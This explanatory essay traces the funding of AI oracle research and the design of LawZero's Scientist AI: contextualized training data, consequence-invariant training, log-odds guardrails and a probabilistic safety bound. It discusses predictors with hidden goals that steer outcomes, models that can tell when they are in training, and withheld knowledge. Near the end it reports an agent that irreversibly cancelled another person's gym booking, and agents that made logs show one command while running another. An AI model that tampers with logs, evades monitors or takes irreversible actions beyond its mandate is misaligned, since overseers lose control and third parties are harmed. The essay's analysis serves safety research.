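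Publications are the best guide to how much work was done over the whole decade. Nine papers and long studies contain most of the technical work: Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper on oracles, DeepMind's two on causal diagrams, Cohen and colleagues on the sealed room, Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives, Holtman on counterfactual planning, Chan and then Oesterheld and colleagues on scoring rules, and Hubinger and colleagues on predictive models. Around twenty essays and forum posts contain most of the rest. If each paper took a year of full-time work, counting all its authors' time, and each post took two weeks, the total is about ten years of one person's work. Either guess could be wrong by a factor of two, so the total might be anywhere from five to twenty years.

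At $200,000 per person-year, a $100,000 salary doubled as in McAleese's calculation, ten person-years of work cost $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $4 million. Even $4 million over the decade is less than 4% of what funders and companies spent on AI safety in 2023. The cash cost was probably lower, since students are paid less and some people wrote in their spare time. But the estimate leaves out unpublished work and the hours people spent arguing in comment threads, where several of the most useful objections first appeared.

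### Why the effort stayed small

Leech and colleagues used the word "neglect" about one of Holtman's results, on how to keep an AI system willing to accept correction, and they thought that a shortage of money was holding back some good work. But a research effort can also be small because people examined the subject and reasonably dropped it, whereas "neglect" suggests that they overlooked something promising.

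One possibility is that researchers had no suitable systems to experiment on. Armstrong's toy network of 2017 could not have persuaded anyone, so experiments on persuasion had to wait for capable language models. When those arrived, Hubinger and colleagues could test their ideas on GPT-3.5. Interest revived in 2022 and 2023, which supports this explanation. It doesn't account for everything, though, because Hudson's later experiments on incentives needed only small networks, and someone could have run them in 2017.

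The revival also came when grants were becoming harder to get. Bergal (2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just gone bankrupt, and its charitable fund had closed. McAleese estimated that FTX's fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022.

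Another possibility is that the theory was stuck, which is fairly convincing for myopia. By 2021 Xu and Hubinger had found that short-sighted motives were not enough for safety, Shimi and Hubinger's decision rule had serious problems, and nobody knew how to train a model to follow such a rule. A researcher could sensibly have chosen another problem.

The theory of scoring rules wasn't stuck in the same way. Six years passed between Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper and the general results of Oesterheld and colleagues on forecasts that change their own outcomes. Hudson's theorem came a year later, and Heitzig's set-valued oracle in 2026 relies on mathematics from the 1950s. These results came whenever a few capable people looked for them, which suggests that the subject lacked people, so "neglect" seems a fair description of this part of the work.

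It is harder to argue that funders disliked theory. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the Open Agency Architecture had £50 million in funding for about five people. It is a plan to have AI build a simulation of the world that people can understand and then prove that the AI's actions respect their preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies cooperation and conflict between future AI systems, had an income of nearly £3.4 million in the previous year and about 15 staff. Both subjects were at least as far from practical use as counterfactual oracles.

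Better-funded areas of AI safety had organisations to receive the money. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, and historically it made most of its medium and large grants to organisations. The people who studied oracles were scattered among several institutions with other priorities, and no organisation existed that could have put a large grant into the work. This may explain the difference in funding, but it is impossible to tell from the totals of grants awarded whether people asked for money to study oracles and were refused, or never asked.

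Interest may also have moved to other ways of training question-answering AI. In debate, two models argue for rival answers and a judge decides which was more convincing. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with a model's help on smaller ones, and a new model learns to give the same answer. Byrnes pointed out in 2019 that debate seemed to be mainly a method for building oracles, so a researcher who left counterfactual oracles for debate was still working on question-answering AI.

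These methods eventually attracted a lot of money. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to Leech and colleagues' review, lists amplification, debate and Hubinger's "market-making" in a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead, but notes that the first two had continued under other names. Their successors belonged to scalable oversight, the attempt to help people supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Leech and colleagues thought the big companies were "betting the farm" on it, and estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 30 people and computing power worth about $100 million, some 3,000 times Hudson's grant.

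This explanation fits the evidence best, but it applies to question-answering AI in general. Debate and amplification don't answer the question about incentives that Armstrong started with, which is whether a system rewarded for accurate forecasts would try to change the world. In debate, a judge rewards a debater after reading its argument, so the debater learns to influence the judge, and researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend. So although large teams were training systems to answer questions, very few people were asking what such a system gains when its readers act on the answer.

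Finally, some researchers may have accepted Gwern's argument that customers would choose agents anyway, which would have given them little reason to spend years making oracles safe.

### The money behind LawZero

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Waters reported in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) that it had a staff of 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). At that rate, about $20 million a year, LawZero could spend in five or six weeks what the earlier research probably cost in ten years.

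The donors were familiar ones, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who were behind the two largest sources of AI safety funding in McAleese's figures for 2023, as well as Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. People who could have paid for a large programme on non-agentic AI a few years earlier were therefore willing to do so in 2025. By then, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was running an organisation they could give to. Companies had also begun to sell agents, and the worry about them was no longer hypothetical. We can't tell from the donations which of these changes mattered most.

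LawZero also needs money to train large models, while earlier work, such as a proof about scoring rules, cost little more than a researcher's salary. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said the first donations were meant to pay for a demonstration of the method, which could then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training on the scale of the leading commercial systems. He thought a system that guards against an AI agent has to be at least as smart as the agent. If he is right, the cost of a useful Scientist AI will rise with the cost of the agents it watches.

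A further grant brought the total LawZero had raised to more than US$35 million. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The same article mentioned a major grant from the Gates Foundation. LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for. That month, Canada and Germany also signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

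The amount became public on 16 September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, this is about US$216 million, seven times what LawZero had at its launch and nearly twice the 2023 total for all AI safety work in McAleese's figures. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, or a little over C$160 million. The two shares add up to slightly more than the announced maximum.

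BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the money as secured, but LawZero itself said "up to", so the final amount could be smaller. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing centre in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C. It did not say how it would divide the money among these plans. Computing on this scale is expensive, so the share left for the kind of theory that Armstrong, Demski and Hudson worked on may be small.

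The ministers' reasons were partly about safety. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". He and Solomon also wanted their countries to depend less on foreign technology, a reason for funding AI research that never came up in the debates about oracles.

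## Scientist AI: training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI project, which Canada and Germany have agreed to fund, is based on a distinction between predicting what agents will do and being an agent. A detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to commit burglary. Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a safer alternative to the agents that AI companies were building. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues formalized the design mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) and argued that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

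In their view, there are two ways current training can create goals that nobody specified. Language models learn to imitate human text, which people write to pursue their own aims. Training on human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid both imitating people and training on their feedback.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They want a system with high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that sorts photographs is not goal-directed if it is trained only to fit the data, but it would acquire a preference if its designers gave one category double weight.

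### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a software company announces on 3 March, "Our patch is safe." An ordinary language model trained on the announcement would learn to write similar sentences. This example combines two from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, one about a company's claim and the other about a software patch.

Scientist AI's pipeline first rewrites a company's claim that its patch is safe as "Company X stated on 3 March that its patch is safe," which is true whether or not the patch is safe. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization and the resulting record a communication act. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of running programs enter the data as plain facts. For example, if an engineer installs the patch on a test machine and the machine crashes, the crash is a plain fact.

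A neural network, the predictor, then learns to estimate how probable statements are. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability each statement should have after updating a prior (initial probabilities that favour simple explanations) on a fixed dataset. Suppose the patch has a prior probability of 0.9 of being safe. The company would have a 0.99 chance of announcing that a safe patch is safe and a 0.9 chance of saying the same about an unsafe one, so the announcement raises the estimate only to about 0.91. If the test machine had a 0.02 chance of crashing with a safe patch and a 0.6 chance with an unsafe one, the crash then lowers the estimate to about 0.25.

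The dataset never records as fact whether the patch is safe, so the predictor has to learn this indirectly. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is a communication act, the proposals must include the claim itself, in this case "the patch is safe". The predictor estimates each proposal's probability, and training adjusts these estimates so that together they explain the data. The same unobserved fact may help to explain the announcement, the crash and later complaints from customers. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that this will make facts about the world more useful to the predictor than habits of speech.

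This would let people ask Scientist AI whether a proposed solution works, whereas Hubinger and colleagues could only ask a language model what a report on a problem would say. The popularity of a claim would count only as evidence about the people who make it. If flat-Earth text filled the internet, as Fornasiere and colleagues imagine, a predictor trained on contextualized data would learn more about flat-Earthers.

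In the last stage, deployment, ordinary code called the scaffold queries the predictor and determines what to release or do. Before acting, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail to estimate the risk of a harmful event H that people have specified. Suppose an agent proposes installing the patch on a hospital's servers, and H is a failure of the hospital's computers. The guardrail compares the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the action. If installing the patch raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.3, the log-odds rise by about 3.7. The scaffold blocks the action if the rise reaches a threshold α. It applies the same test before releasing an answer, because an answer can also cause harm.

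The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. This may be wrong for a patch, since an unpatched server stays open to attack. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail output a range of probabilities for the harm, so the system could defer a decision when the range is wide.

Much of the pipeline is still a specification. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. The predictor has to start training from random weights, because an existing language model has already learned from text that was not contextualized.

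### What the training rule forbids

Consequence-invariant training never selects a candidate predictor for the effects of deploying its predictions. The rule applies to the training objective, to the way each step changes the network and to the choice of which saved copy to use. It forbids:

- rewarding the predictor when its answers lead to good results, or when users approve of them;
- favouring predictors whose answers seem likely to cause less harm;
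- feeding the results of deployment back into the same training run;
- choosing among saved copies, called checkpoints, by their error after deployment.

Bengio and colleagues ban choosing checkpoints by their accuracy in use, because a forecast can become more accurate by changing the outcome, as the concert example showed. Selecting checkpoints this way would reward forecasts that influence outcomes, as Krueger's outer loop did. They therefore allow selection only by measures calculated from the fixed dataset.

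The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers. Outcomes observed after deployment may also enter a larger dataset for a later training run. If a laboratory trained a series of predictors and kept the designs that forecast best after deployment, it would again reward influence on outcomes, even if every training run obeyed the rule.

To define the rule mathematically, Bengio and colleagues consider relabelling possible futures. A permitted relabelling, σ, leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the prior probabilities. For example, it can swap heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Let Q_t be the predictor after training step t, and ν the probability that training takes a given step. Training is consequence-invariant if

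ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

for every permitted σ. A process that favoured predictors for making the coin land heads would break this equation, because relabelling would turn its favourites into predictors that make it land tails.

One of their examples shows how this kind of symmetry can prevent a predictor from steering outcomes towards a hidden goal. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor announces a probability of moving up between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden goal could hold the number near 5 by announcing a high probability of moving up when the number is below 5 and a low one when it is above. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't do this. If it announces 0.6 for a move up from 3, it must announce 0.4 for a move up from −3, so any pull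 towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5.

But the symmetry does allow a pull towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. This exception is awkward because a market calmed to make it easier to forecast may be a symmetric target of the same kind. The requirement also applies to the training process, not to every predictor produced along the way, since a randomly initialised network makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues have not yet established exactly how the equation relates to the rule stated in words.

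Engineers can check the rule stated in words by reading the training code, without interpreting the network. But an oracle trained only on historical records already obeys this rule, and Hudson and Treutlein showed that such an oracle might or might not turn out consequence-blind. Although the rule removes the reward for manipulation, training could still produce a manipulative predictor. The safety bound addresses that possibility.

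### The safety bound

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this comparison come from the ideal posterior, because nobody knows the true ones. The bound is then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If all possible randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which gives no reassurance.

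The proof is short. The probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training ends in a band times the dangerous fraction of that band. That fraction is at most C_bad times its value at initialisation, which was at most R_shell. Since the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the result as a formal safety case. But most of the safety depends on the two factors being small, which Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments.

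For R_shell, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were initially healthy. If harming each user takes 100 bad replies, the guardrail has to wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If one network in 100 made each of these errors, independently of the others, the fraction of networks making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

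They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks use the same internal features for many answers, so their errors often occur together. A network that misclassified one kind of flattery as harmless encouragement might approve thousands of bad replies for that reason. If one network in 100 had this flaw, and the flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction would be 1%, because such a network is dangerous by their definition even if it has no hidden goal.

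An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. Within a band, it bounds the dangerous fraction after training by

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of ways in which the predictor's answers can vary, and Ψ measures how rare the harmful pattern is per dimension. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K measures how well the information available to training happens to single out dangerous networks, and K_μ allows for a biased starting distribution. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be far larger than the other terms, because only a small fraction of possible questions are critical to any one harm.

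In the simplest case, a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 are critical, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least half of its squared error falls on the critical ones. The fraction of dangerous predictors is then below 10^−350,000. If the errors instead rose and fell together in ten groups, one of which held all the critical questions, the same formula would guarantee only that the fraction is below about 8%. According to the appendix, the protection can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. The protection therefore depends critically on how strongly errors are correlated, which nobody has measured for this design.

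The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The researchers suggest testing this by checking whether gradients and other quantities available during training can be used to distinguish dangerous networks from safe ones with the same loss. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous networks in a band would show that R_shell is large, but a failed search would not show that it is small. Random initialisation almost never yields a network that already predicts well, so the low-loss bands, which matter most, are also the hardest to sample.

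| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a signal |
| Training approaches the ideal posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
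| The ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

Anyone who doubts the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. If training approaches the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result guarantees nothing about the predictor before that limit. It also needs the last assumption in the table, which is substantial because small risks can add up. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, which is below the threshold, and the increases add. The odds then grow by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. The designers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

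The bound also does not cover misuse, or harm from unintentional errors that follow no pattern. If the dataset contains no evidence of a hazard, even the ideal posterior will miss it.

### What came from earlier oracle research

Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from the "counter-factual disconnection" approach in a 2017 paper on AI containment by James Babcock, Janos Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy. They place that paper and the 2012 review by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in a tradition of containing a superintelligence that already exists. They aim instead to train the system while it is contained, so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences.

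Fornasiere and colleagues also credit "existing work on oracles" for their approach to forecasts that change the outcome, which is to train on counterfactual questions. They ask what would happen if the system gave the answer q, for many values of q, whereas Armstrong's questions suppose that nobody reads the answer.

Michael Cohen published his work on a boxed agent with a reward limited to one episode before he co-authored the 2025 and 2026 papers on Scientist AI. His involvement is not enough to show that Scientist AI developed from that agent, since the 2026 paper does not cite it and the designs differ in that Cohen's agent maximised a reward. The paper also doesn't cite Armstrong and O'Rorke on counterfactual oracles or Krueger's experiments, although its rule about checkpoints would prevent the kind of selection that Krueger studied. It does cite Hubinger's work on inner optimizers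 and the paper by Perdomo and colleagues that named performative prediction. The later researchers therefore knew part of the earlier literature, but these citations are not evidence that the rest of it influenced the design.

### Self-fulfilling answers

The predictor treats its own published answer as an intervention, something set from outside, and works out the effects. In the bank example, it should say that announcing 0.3 would make the probability of a run 0.35. The scaffold then looks for an announcement q that satisfies

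q = Q(run | do(announce q)),

where "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, the solution is again 0.4, its only fixed point. If no announcement satisfies the equation, the scaffold can choose one that comes close.

This design separates two tasks that Oesterheld and colleagues had studied in a single forecaster. The predictor estimates the effect of every possible answer, and the scaffold decides which one to publish. The design uses a stop-gradient much as Demski described, so no training signal passes back to the predictor through the published answer. Bengio and colleagues propose one way to build this into the training objective, but have not checked whether their method satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

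When several answers would each come true if given, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing the answer that "commits the least about the future". If this means the least certain forecast, the startup founder would get the answer 0.8. Either rule still influences her company, but her advisers could read the rule and object to it. Heitzig's set-valued answer is an attempt to remove the choice.

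A harder problem is teaching the predictor how people react to its forecasts, because records from before anyone used it contain no such reactions. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations where predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also require that any cause at work in the future was already at work in the past. It is uncertain whether what the predictor learns from these situations would carry over to a bank run, and Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such counterfactual questions accurately an open problem.

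### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

An inner optimizer might arise in the predictor's weights even though nothing rewards its goal. According to the 2026 paper, the bound is the same whether an inner optimizer or an ordinary mistake causes a harmful pattern. In either case the guardrail has to underestimate harm many times over, and networks that do so should be rare at any given loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

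Training the predictor this way does not rule out an inner optimizer. Armstrong's two oracles could coordinate without communicating, and an inner optimizer could likewise coordinate with itself across questions, because the same network answers all of them.

A related worry is that a model might recognise training and behave differently during it. In a LawZero study listed on its research page, Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and others disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as the common training technique dropout does, or added random noise. The models easily identified the disturbed sentence, often without error, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise. The researchers discuss whether this could give a model a sign that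 it is in training. They tested ordinary language models and found no deception, but the result suggests that a network may be able to detect such signs.

A predictor might also encode information that its outputs leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI partly addresses it by having the Explainer write its reasons as sentences and the predictor estimate the probability of each one. A false conclusion should then conflict with some of the stated reasons, which raises the training loss. This check misses knowledge that the network cannot put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem remains partly unsolved.

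In his conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed a weaker guarantee, that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 paper calls the corresponding property "epistemic caution". With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a predictor fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the ideal posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask.

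If knowledge is withheld on a scientific question, the user may only miss a discovery, but in a guardrail withholding it can be as harmful as lying. Suppose part of the network has detected a flaw in a program, but the network cannot express it and estimates the risk of harm at the usual rate for such programs. The guardrail would let the program run. The design relies on wide safety margins to catch such cases, but they will catch only those in which the stated estimate is already close to the limit.

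### Several predictors at once

The safety guarantee covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several to future work. Hudson and Treutlein had described a case where such interactions matter, in which two companies' oracles forecast the same prices. If both oracles were Scientist AIs, each could treat its own announcement as an intervention, but it would still have to predict the other's as part of the world.

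LawZero's plans already involve more than one model. Fornasiere and colleagues propose using another instance of Scientist AI to screen users' questions for harm, and Lu and Bengio allow for several supervisory models monitoring one agent. If these models were trained on the same data, they might also make the same mistakes, so adding a second one could help less than it appears to.

### Outside criticism and the evidence so far

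*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as an agent, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. That objection does not apply to the 2026 design, where the predictor explicitly models the effects of its own published answers.

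The worry about success is harder to dismiss, because a predictor without goals can still serve as the main component of an agent, as Dai's committee example showed. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent such a use. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to limit misuse by letting the public ask only about facts, and not about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. This restriction would also rule out many useful questions, including Dai's request for the research that people would go on to write.

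Scientist AI handles the danger that troubled Hubinger and colleagues, a hostile AI behind the text, better than a language model does. If the evidence pointed to a hidden hostile agent, the ideal posterior would assign more probability to that explanation, and the guardrail's estimate of harm would rise. But if the trained predictor wrongly ruled out that explanation, the argument would again depend on R_shell being small.

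Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, but neither of the two 2026 papers on the design reports results from a trained Scientist AI predictor, and LawZero's research page lists none, so the design is still untested at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work was under way and that they would evaluate each component in turn. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a predictor distinguishes "the patch is safe" from "the company said the patch is safe", and whether its answers stay consistent when a question is paraphrased or translated. A preliminary test could train an existing language model further on contextualized data, which would take less compute but would not show how a predictor trained from scratch would behave.

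### Competition from agents

Gwern argued in 2016 that agents would outperform tools because they can choose what to learn and because customers want things done. Bengio and colleagues respond by separating the part that acts, the scaffold, from the part that must be honest, the predictor. The scaffold can search databases, run programs and call other models, while the predictor only judges. The predictor may use what the tools return, as long as training never rewards it for using them to change the world.

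This answers the objection about usefulness better than the one about learning. If two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI gives weight to both and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. People or a separate program can choose the experiment, but the predictor can learn from the result only in a later training run. An agent that learns continually from its own experiments would avoid this delay. Bengio and colleagues also argue that their predictor could match a language model's abilities with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this.

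The question has changed since 2016, because companies now sell agents and LawZero wants to supply a guardrail for them. Lu and Bengio describe a case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place. It removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo the cancellation. A predictor that estimated the harm to other people beforehand might well have prevented this while letting the man keep using his agent.

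But a guardrail needs accurate information about what the agent is doing. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a log show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a log would assess the wrong command. Lu and Bengio therefore treat Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, alongside limits on access and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

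All these layers cost money and time, so a company that leaves them out will have a cheaper and faster agent. In 2019, Byrnes expected the same competition between careful and careless builders of agents, and a better predictor does not remove it.
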